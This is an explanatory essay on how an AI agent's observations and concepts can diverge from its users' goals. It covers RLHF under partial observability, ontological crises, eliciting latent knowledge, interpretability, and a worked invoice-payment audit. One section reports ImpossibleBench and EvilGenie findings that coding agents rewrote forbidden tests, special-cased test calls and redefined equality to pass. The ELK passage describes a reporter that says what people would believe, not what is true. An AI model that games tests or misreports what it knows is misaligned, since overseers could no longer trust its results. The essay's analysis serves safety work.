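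The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The user values both kinds of success at 11, but the comparisons depend only on their average. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely would make the same comparisons if success were worth 21 with errors discarded and 1 with normal logging. More comparisons could not rule out these values. A system that settled on them would train the agent to discard errors, even though the system knew exactly what the evaluator had seen.

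Lang and colleagues give a precise condition for when the values are recoverable, apart from an added constant that affects no choice:

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Γ turns rewards for individual states into values for whole courses of events, and B turns those values into the apparent values of logs. The set im Γ contains all the values for courses of events that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The set ker B contains every change in those values that averages out to zero in each log and so leaves the evaluator's choices unchanged. If the two sets share anything except zero, more than one assignment of values fits the feedback, and some of those assignments may be unsafe.

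The NumPy example refines the earlier check of a goal against an agent's classes. Two outcomes that produce the same log are in the same class for the evaluator, so no single judgement can distinguish them. A learning system sometimes can, if other judgements reveal what the parts of each outcome are worth. This works only because the total value is the sum of rewards for separate states, which is a strong assumption about what people care about.

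In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best plan, while the corrected version found it in three. The theory left the outcome open in both CUDA cases. The corrected version failed in the one with even odds and succeeded in the other, a success the researchers attribute to luck. The researchers also prove that when the condition holds, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered values.

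Those beliefs are hard to know because evaluators interpret the same log differently, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler procedure for cases where the observations contain nothing that the reward model can interpret better than the evaluator can. During training, developers give the reward model only what the evaluator saw. This prevents it from learning to associate the evaluator's approval with the command that discarded the errors, because that command appears in the full record but not in the log.

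Developers can also improve the evaluator's view, as researchers did in 2017 by adding lines to the picture. They could pay for full inspections of some results and use cheaper partial views for the rest. They could also let the evaluator ask the agent what happened, but this works only if the developers can extract the information the model has.

### When everyone sees the same facts

A map of what the evaluator could see would have shown that the robot's video lacked depth information and that the CUDA log was missing errors. A list of what the visible tests covered would have shown the weakness of the database score. Other errors in a goal remain even if the agent and the evaluator see everything observable.

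*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the specification. If the specification implied that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. The agents were instructed to prioritize the specification, so they could pass the tests only by disobeying. They could read both the specification and the tests, and anyone reading an agent's code could see the conflict.

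On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible versions in which one expected value was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which the tests required two incompatible answers. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9 per cent. Some agents rewrote the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, counted how often the test had called a function and varied the result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

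The wording of the goal greatly affected how often agents passed tests by violating the specification. The loosest prompt asked them to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible because the two conflicted. On short problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 passed up to 92 per cent under looser prompts, but only 1 per cent when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85 per cent to 33. On the software projects, Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These differences are not explained by missing facts, but by the loose prompt's failure to specify which instruction took priority.

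Mapping what the agents could affect would still have helped, since an agent that can edit the tests can raise its own score. Making the tests read-only removed that option, though agents could still give special answers. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it examined gamed tests, even on clearly specified problems. Models that solved more of the problems generally gamed the tests less. But because the test set stayed the same, the study could not rule out that better models still game tests on harder tasks.

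An evaluator can also see all of an agent's work and still misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from the hidden errors in Lang and colleagues' examples, because the damage comes after the conversation ends, when the user acts on the advice. It proposes simulating the likely consequences and asking for feedback in light of them. In the office, a manager might inspect every file and approve the tidied folder on Monday, then discover on Thursday that a client wanted the old price list. A later review would catch this mistake, but a longer list of what the agent and the manager could see on Monday would not, because nothing was hidden then.

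People may also agree on all the facts, including the consequences, and still want different things. If one colleague would keep every old budget and another would delete them, an agent that learns from both receives contradictory feedback about the same folder. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator whose values never change, so they don't address this problem. An office has to decide whose wishes count before anyone can write the agent's goal.

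## What if the agent divides the world into different things than people do?

Even when colleagues agree on what they want, the agent has to connect their words with something in its own model of the office. An agent that files a report and its charts separately may have nothing in its model that matches "a piece of work". Philosophers have argued for decades about a simpler case, a frog catching flies.

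### Flies or moving spots

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues recorded signals from the nerve fibres that leave a frog's eye. Some fibres responded mainly to small dark objects moving into view. A frog will snap at almost any small thing that moves, including a pellet, but it will starve among dead flies because they lie still. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog's brain represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving spots.

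Watching frogs at a pond can't show whether they hunt flies or spots, because nearly every small dark thing that moves there is an insect. Either kind of frog would snap at the same moments and eat the same meals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle the question either, since both kinds would have left equally many offspring. Ruth Millikan answered that the frog's brain represents food, because only food explains how snapping helped its ancestors. Karen Neander argued that it represents a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to detect. All three positions are consistent with a frog swallowing a pellet.

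The frog may treat a fly and a pellet alike even if they look different enough to count as separate states under Ay and Löhr's definition, so the mistake need not come from its eyes.

"Frogs hunt flies" was a good enough description at the pond, but it would not have warned a keeper who stocked a tank with rolling pellets that the frog would fill its stomach with them. With an AI agent, the person who wrote the goal decides what counts as a mistake, so part of the philosophers' dispute does not arise. The practical difficulty remains, because an agent that keeps the files somebody needs and one that keeps the files somebody opened this year may behave identically in every test. The difference may appear only when a colleague returns from a year's leave and needs files that the second agent did not keep.

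### A corridor with an extra square

Even a goal that fits the agent's ontology perfectly can become undefined if the agent later adopts a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms, so if the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

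His proposed remedy is to translate the new model's states into the old one's. A map φ gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

Here s′ is a state in the new model and s a state in the old one. To find φ, de Blanc uses a second map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, taking a step there and translating back should give the same result as taking the step in the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

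He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
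|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the map, the original goal still takes the agent to the right end of the new corridor. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not consider. In the old corridor, square 3 was both the third from the left and the last before the right end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the map sends the agent to the fourth. If whoever set the goal had meant "third from the left", the agent would end up in the wrong place. As with the flies and the spots, nobody had a reason to say which description they meant while both fit the old surroundings.

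De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His program reached different answers from different starting points, so he kept the best of ten runs. The method also starts with a model that a programmer understands, and nobody wrote a language model's ontology by hand. De Blanc considered defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, but rejected this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those effects.

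### Caring about ghosts

The mismatch can also start with people's own models of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level models, as Steiner's trip to the gym does. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explores this problem further in *The Pointers Problem*.

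People's values mostly concern latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. A person who sees a smile infers happiness and wants that happiness to be real. People also care about strangers they will never meet, so their values depend on facts they will never learn. Wentworth gives the difficult example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Merely believing that the ghosts were happy would not satisfy this person, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world is the one they want. An AI that tries to help a person therefore faces the pointers problem, which is to work out what in the world, if anything, each item in the person's model refers to.

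Wentworth considers letting the AI show people pictures of possible worlds and learn from their rankings. But people might rank a world with a massacre as highly as a peaceful one if the picture didn't show the massacre. This is a more serious version of the problem with the evaluator who sees only part of the log. Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly would help only if their model of the world included those actions, and a premodern thinker's model wouldn't have included genetic engineering.

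If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the person's errors and predicts badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern, whereas ghosts form no such pattern. In the office, "the budget" is more like a tree, while "the way Anna would have wanted it" may be closer to a ghost if Anna never had a view.

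### Two reporters that pass the same training

Even if the agent's model contains what a person cares about, the person still needs a way to extract it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people use the forecasts to decide which actions are safe. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because that helps it forecast the video, but the people watching see a diamond. So the developers train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the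 vault?" They can check its answers only when people know the truth.

One kind of reporter, the direct translator, finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. Another kind, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
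| Diamond in place, camera clear | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, camera clear | no | no | yes |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of the camera | no | yes | no |

Training on the first two rows cannot distinguish the reporters, and people need the right answer most in the third row. More examples of the first two kinds would not help, because in those cases "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" go together as closely as flies and moving spots do at the pond.

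Christiano and colleagues had reasons to fear that training would favour the human simulator. Translating between two very different models might be very complicated, while predicting what people will conclude could be simpler. The simulator would even score better if people made mistakes in the training answers, because it would reproduce them. But the report deals with worst cases. They propose a training strategy and then look for any conceivable situation in which the strategy would fail. This is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it does not show which reporter ordinary training would produce. The outcome depends largely on how far the predictor's ontology is from the human one, and researchers have some evidence about that distance.

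### Do models come to share concepts?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, but researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models trained only on text. For each picture, they found the nearest neighbours among the other pictures, then checked how many of those neighbours' captions were also nearest neighbours of the picture's own caption.

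The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. They argue that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Colours show a similar convergence. Arranging them by which colour words appear together in text, or by which colours appear together in photographs, gives roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

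If this is right, the translator's job may be manageable, because the model will already have something close to the human concept. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the measure looks at ten neighbours, fewer than two of them match on average. This is still more than chance, which would give 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,001 unrelated items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

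Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike because of how similarity is measured. Some measures give higher scores when networks use more numbers to represent each item, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the score for networks with more layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the pairs no longer belonged together, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

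It is useful for a model and a person to treat the same things as similar, but they may still draw a category's boundaries differently. A model might represent a draft as similar to the finished report, as a person would, but also classify a signed contract as a "draft" when the person would never delete it.

The mathematical case for convergence also needs an assumption that often fails for agents. Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an ideal world in which each event produces a distinct observation in every sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the statistics must then be identical in every medium. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs differ. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and no photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs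 carry the same information, and they found that longer, more detailed captions brought the language and vision models closer. A larger model will not converge on a distinction missing from its inputs, such as whether a colleague still needs the budget.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but asks what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a representation. As with the frog, two networks could agree perfectly about small dark moving spots without either representing flies.

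### Agreement where worlds overlap

Bosch and colleagues explain the same findings differently. They argue that systems develop similar representations where their sensors, actions, goals and data overlap. The networks in these studies overlap a great deal because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the categories. These networks resemble one another and the human brain, but the resemblance may not extend to systems that learn from material people did not make or organize.

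If there is one best representation, a network that still differs from it is worse. Bosch and colleagues instead expect lasting differences that suit each system's circumstances. They predict that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not see the world as a person does. They cite image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and improvements in performance that did not make networks more like brains. They accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal.

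Their paper argues from existing studies, and its main prediction still needs testing on networks whose data, senses and tasks are much less like those of humans. The limits Huh and colleagues place on their own claim support that prediction, though, because they also expect differences where inputs differ. The overlap account seems the safer guide for someone writing a goal today. It suggests checking where a particular agent's world overlaps with the user's, rather than relying on scale to bring the two together.

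By Dalla Riva's theorem, a language model benefits from a distinction in training only as much as the distinction reduces its prediction error. Suppose two equally common states differ only in that, after a certain phrase, the next word is "keep" with probability 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. A model that merges them gives "keep" a probability of 0.5 in both and loses an average of about 0.029 bits each time the phrase comes up. If that happens once in a million words, the average loss is about 0.00000003 bits a word. A slight preference for simplicity could outweigh that loss and lead the model to merge the states, even if the distinction matters enormously to one office.

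Dalla Riva also concludes that examples in the prompt do not increase the number of states a model with fixed weights can separate, though further training can. If this holds for large models, explaining "needed" carefully in the instructions will help only if the model already represents the difference between what is needed and what is not.

### Chess ideas that no person taught

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned with much less human data, by playing against itself instead of studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for patterns behind its plans. They kept patterns that carried information absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then tried to teach these patterns to four grandmasters, chess players of the highest rank.

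Each grandmaster first solved puzzles in which the right answer was AlphaZero's move, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages and the total number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
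| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This suggests that people can learn some concepts that a machine developed alone. But the evidence is weak because the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues also discarded patterns that another AI could not learn, and their method finds only concepts of a simple mathematical form. The study therefore cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn.

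The differences that Schut and colleagues describe are mostly about priorities. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the enemy king, which later made it worth sacrificing AlphaZero's queen. Grandmasters know each idea in this plan. The researchers suspect that human players follow rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that lead them to dismiss such plans. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

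AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had the same board, rules and aim of winning as human players. By Bosch and colleagues' account, its concepts should therefore overlap with theirs. An agent that manages an office has a much vaguer aim and pursues it through different senses than people do.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth expects AI systems to share most human concepts, because he thinks many of these are natural abstractions, meaning patterns (such as trees) that any capable mind would find useful. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* he traces his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, to this point. Yudkowsky had written that the thoughts inside a model such as GPT-3 are very likely alien and mostly wouldn't translate into human terms.

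Wentworth gives this view perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right. He thinks that if human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful AI's ontology, the AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what they meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever matched its own notion of "human". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would yield only loose correlations. Wentworth would then consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. If natural abstractions mostly exist, all these approaches become possible again, though nobody has yet made them work.

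Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than Wentworth's summary of his view. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more mismatch in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on the mind trying to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He believes that human values are largely of this kind, as is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether today's training methods can point an AI at any chosen goal, even one it represents well. Wentworth answered that he also doubts that they can, and that his hopes rest on other methods.

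Another participant in the discussion objected that to predict people well, an AI will need a good model of what they want, including concepts that depend on human minds. That seems right for an AI trained on human writing, but it can use this model to predict people without using it to choose its own actions.

The studies of convergence mostly compare pictures, captions and names of things. They do not settle the two men's disagreement, which is about concepts that few of the studies cover. Yudkowsky's ordering is still useful for much more modest goals. "Move the PDF files" depends only on the files. "Tidy" depends on what people find easy to search, so it is closer to "easy to understand" than it looks. An agent that uses the word fluently may still draw its boundary in a different place than people do.

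### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can now study some of these questions by looking inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy receives the numbers from a single point in the original model's processing and describes them in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers.

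In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activity at the end of the first mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" or otherwise followed the change. The description was therefore more than a plausible story, because it reflected something that affected the model's choice.

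The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in another language. Reading the replies alone would not have revealed why the model made this mistake.

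Such a pair resembles the reporter in the vault, but its reward depends on reconstructing the numbers rather than on a person's approval, so training gives it less incentive to tell people what they would believe anyway. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that named a particular king when the text had mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points were more reliable. The descriptions also start from summaries that another model wrote, and they consist of human words, so a concept with no human name might come out as the nearest familiar one. That would hide the mismatch that someone checking an agent's ontology needs to find.

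Other tools look for individual concepts. The Jacobian lens reads out words that a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe early results from a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, the original lens found a sparse workspace of concepts that a model can put into words, separate from its more automatic processing. A tool that reads this workspace may miss distinctions that the model makes outside it.

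In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had turned from trying to fully explain how networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and the company already uses tools that do this in monitors. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

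## How would one draw up such a map for an AI agent?

There is no established standard for such a map. One could combine steps from research on animal senses, the theory of agents and safety engineering, but the separate steps have better support than the combination.

Suppose a small firm with a warehouse wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Roughly, the owner wants suppliers who have delivered to be paid on time and nobody else to be paid. She first words the goal as "Pay every genuine invoice once, when the goods have been delivered."

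### Listing the inputs and tools

The firm should make its list from the record of an actual run, including the full prompt that the harness sends, because a product description may not mention what the harness leaves out. Here is what such a record might show:

| Input or tool | What the agent receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | the email and a picture of the invoice's first page | later pages, and the technical header showing which server sent the email |
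| Supplier list | each supplier's name, phone number and bank account | who last changed the entry |
| Purchase orders | what the firm ordered and at what price | whether it came |
| Ledger | the payments that the bookkeeper has entered | payments since last Friday, when she last entered any |
| Payment tool | "accepted" or an error message | whether the money arrived |
| Email tool | "sent" | whether anyone read the message |

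The right-hand column takes the most work, because somebody has to ask the warehouse staff and the bookkeeper what they know that the agent doesn't. Bueno-Guerra has suggested that journals might require every study of several species to include a paragraph on how the researchers considered each species' senses, actions and social life. A firm could ask for a similar page about an agent before giving it access to the firm's bank account.

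### Predicting what the agent can tell apart

Nobody could write out how likely every observation is in every state of a real office, so the firm has to pick the differences that matter to the owner's wish and make a prediction about each.

The agent should be able to tell whether the bank account on an invoice matches the supplier list, since it can read both. It probably can't tell whether a colleague paid the same invoice by hand on Tuesday, at least until the bookkeeper updates the ledger on Friday. It can't see whether the goods have arrived, but it can find out by emailing the warehouse, if somebody answers.

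If the agent reacts to a difference it was not expected to detect, the list of inputs is incomplete. If it doesn't react to a difference it could have detected, the list may still be correct. The agent may not have looked, understood what it saw or cared about it.

### Testing with matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of one situation that differ in a single fact. The testers run the agent on both versions and compare what it does. They work in a copy of the firm's systems with a pretend bank, and start each run afresh so that the agent carries nothing over. Because the agent's choices may be partly random, they run each version several times and compare those runs with one another to see how much its behaviour varies by chance.

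To test whether a delivery affects the agent's behavior, the testers should change the copied office rather than the prompt. They record a delivery in the warehouse software in one version and leave it out of the other. Suppose the agent pays more often in the first version, although nobody gave it access to the warehouse records. The testers investigate and find that the warehouse software emails a receipt to the shared mailbox whenever goods arrive. They would have missed that channel if they had edited only the prompt.

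Biologists' precautions against unintended clues apply here too. The agent could spot a forged invoice by its file name if the testers called it "fake_01.pdf". An easy pair, such as a normal invoice and one for a hundred times the agreed price, serves as a positive control. If the agent pays both, its failure on a harder pair is weak evidence of what it can perceive. The testers should also mix their invoices into a copy of an ordinary week's work, since models may behave differently when a task looks like a test.

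The testers score the agent's choice to pay the invoice, hold it or ask a question. They also record what it looked up first, because an agent that pays the right supplier without opening the supplier list is guessing, and will sooner or later pay the wrong one.

### How good is the discrimination?

For "genuine", the testers take 50 real invoices and forge a copy of each, modelled on frauds the firm has received. Each forgery has a different bank account and a slightly wrong layout. Suppose the agent flags 40 of the 50 forged invoices (80 per cent) and 15 of the 50 genuine ones (30 per cent).

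The 80 per cent would mean little by itself, because an agent that flagged everything would catch every forgery. Psychologists who study perception combine the two figures in a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37.

The formula assumes that every invoice arouses some level of suspicion in the agent, which flags the invoice if that level is above a threshold. Suspicion levels follow one bell curve for genuine invoices and another of the same width for forged ones. The index d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the agent cannot tell genuine invoices from forged ones.

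This separates how well the agent discriminates from how cautious it is. Suppose the owner adds "Don't bother me unless you are fairly sure", and the agent now flags only 5 per cent of genuine invoices. If d′ is still 1.37, it will catch only about 39 per cent of the forgeries. Rewording the goal moves the threshold but doesn't help the agent tell forgeries from genuine invoices. To improve d′, the firm has to give the agent better information or get it to use the information it already has.

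With 50 invoices of each kind, the 95 per cent range for d′ runs from about 0.8 to 1.9. The practical value also depends on how common forgeries are. If the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and 10 are forged, the original agent flags 305 invoices, of which 8 are forged, and misses the other 2 forgeries. Somebody then has to check all 305, and may soon stop checking carefully.

A perfect score needs caution as well. Suppose the firm tells the agent never to pay into an account that is missing from the supplier list, and the agent obeys in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when

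p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At 95 per cent confidence, the agent could still be breaking the rule up to about one time in a hundred. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a violation.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers used 30 invoices ten times each, and the agent always treats the same invoice the same way, they have run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to nearly 10 per cent. The calculation covers only invoices like those in the test, but a real forger will change the forgery until it works. The firm would be safer if the payment software itself refused any account that is not on the list.

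### Setting cues against each other

The forged invoices differed from the genuine ones in both layout and bank account, so a d′ of 1.37 does not show which the agent relied on. To find out, the testers make invoices in which the two cues disagree. Experimenters did much the same when they offered ticks warm liquids other than blood. The table shows the share of invoices the agent might pay:

| | Account on the supplier list | New account |
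|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar layout | 30% | 20% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells repeat the earlier result. The other two show that the agent relies mostly on layout, since changing the layout lowers the payment rate by 40 percentage points and changing the account lowers it by only 10. If a forger copies the layout perfectly, the agent flags 40 per cent of forgeries and 30 per cent of genuine invoices, and d′ falls to about 0.27. The agent will also usually delay payment to an honest supplier that redesigns its invoices.

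In the firm's past records, nearly all invoices with a familiar layout also had the right account. An agent that judged invoices by their layout would therefore have looked reliable in any test that reused old invoices.

### Following the effects outwards

Next, someone has to ask what each tool changes, for whom, when, and whether anyone can undo the change. These questions cover more than the replies the agent receives.

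Suppose the bank accepts a payment, but the connection drops and the payment tool returns an error. The agent tries again, and the supplier gets the money twice. If the bank sends payments overnight, a person could still cancel the second one in the afternoon, but the agent has no reason to alert anybody, because it saw one attempt fail and the next succeed.

The agent can also do harm by sending an email. If it tells a forger that Maria must approve any new account, the forger knows whose name to use in the next attempt.

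The most dangerous tool in this office might be one that looks harmless, such as the ability to update the supplier list. Suppose somebody emails to say that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent enters the new account. From then on, every forged invoice with that account will satisfy the rule about accounts, because the agent has changed the list that the rule depends on.

### Repeating the list for the evaluator

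The finance manager judges the agent's work from a list she receives every Monday, with the supplier, amount and date of each payment. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name looks the same on this list as a genuine one. She doesn't see invoices the agent held back, so she can't tell whether it was right to hold them.

Suppliers still waiting for their money will also phone her. A supplier who was paid twice may say nothing, and a forger won't complain. If the firm corrects or trains the agent based on complaints, paying an invoice will therefore look better than holding it, even when paying is the wrong choice.

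The testers can give the manager matched pairs too, and calculate her d′. If it is near zero for forged invoices, the agent can't learn to recognise them from her approval. She would see more if somebody checked a random sample of invoices every month, including some the agent refused to pay, against the warehouse records and the suppliers' own accounts.

### Checking each term of the goal

The owner's sentence contains three terms that depend on facts about the world. The firm can now check each against the map.

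| Term | Who can observe it | What action would reveal it | What could change it unseen | What to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods delivered | warehouse staff | reading the delivery and return records | staff send faulty goods back after recording their arrival | **Tools:** let the agent read both records. **Goal:** require a recorded delivery and no return |
| Invoice genuine | the supplier | phoning the supplier on the number already on file | a forger takes over the supplier's mailbox, or somebody changes the account on file | **Goal:** pay only into the account on file. **Permissions:** stop the agent from editing the supplier list, and have a person confirm new accounts by phone |
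| Paid once | the bank | checking the bank statement, including pending payments | a colleague pays by hand, or a payment goes through despite an error message | **Tools:** let the agent read the statement, and make the payment tool refuse duplicates. **Goal:** check the statement before trying again |

The agent and the owner may also understand a term differently. Suppose a supplier delivers half an order in March and the rest in April, with an invoice each time. An agent that takes "paid once" to mean once for each order will refuse the second invoice. Another agent might treat a payment reminder as a new invoice. To find such differences, the owner and the agent can separately sort the same twenty awkward cases. Where they disagree, the wording needs work or the agent needs an example.

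The goal might then read: "Pay an invoice into the account on file if the warehouse has recorded the invoiced delivery, nobody has returned the goods, and the bank shows no payment for that delivery. Otherwise hold the invoice and tell Maria why." These conditions replace the word "genuine". The owner wanted the money to reach whoever had delivered the goods, and the conditions come closer to that than the agent's opinion of a document.

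### An older method from safety engineering

Safety engineers have long followed a similar order. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), and industries such as aviation, rail and defence use it widely. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

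*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, with arrows for the commands and the feedback. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

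In the third stage, analysts ask a fixed set of questions about each command, and the same questions would work for the invoice agent. They ask whether harm could result if the command is not given, as when a supplier who has delivered never gets paid, or if it is given, as when the agent pays a forger. They also ask whether the command could come at the wrong time, such as before the warehouse has inspected the goods, or last too long, as when a monthly payment continues after the contract has ended. Someone worried about fraud might otherwise forget to consider missing payments.

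STPA starts from losses, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and restates each hazard as a constraint on the system. For example, the hazard "the agent pays an account that no supplier owns" becomes the constraint that the agent must not pay such an account. The mapping procedure follows a similar order but adds the discrimination tests. An arrow labelled "delivery records" in a diagram shows that information is supposed to reach the agent, but not whether the agent behaves differently when the record is empty.

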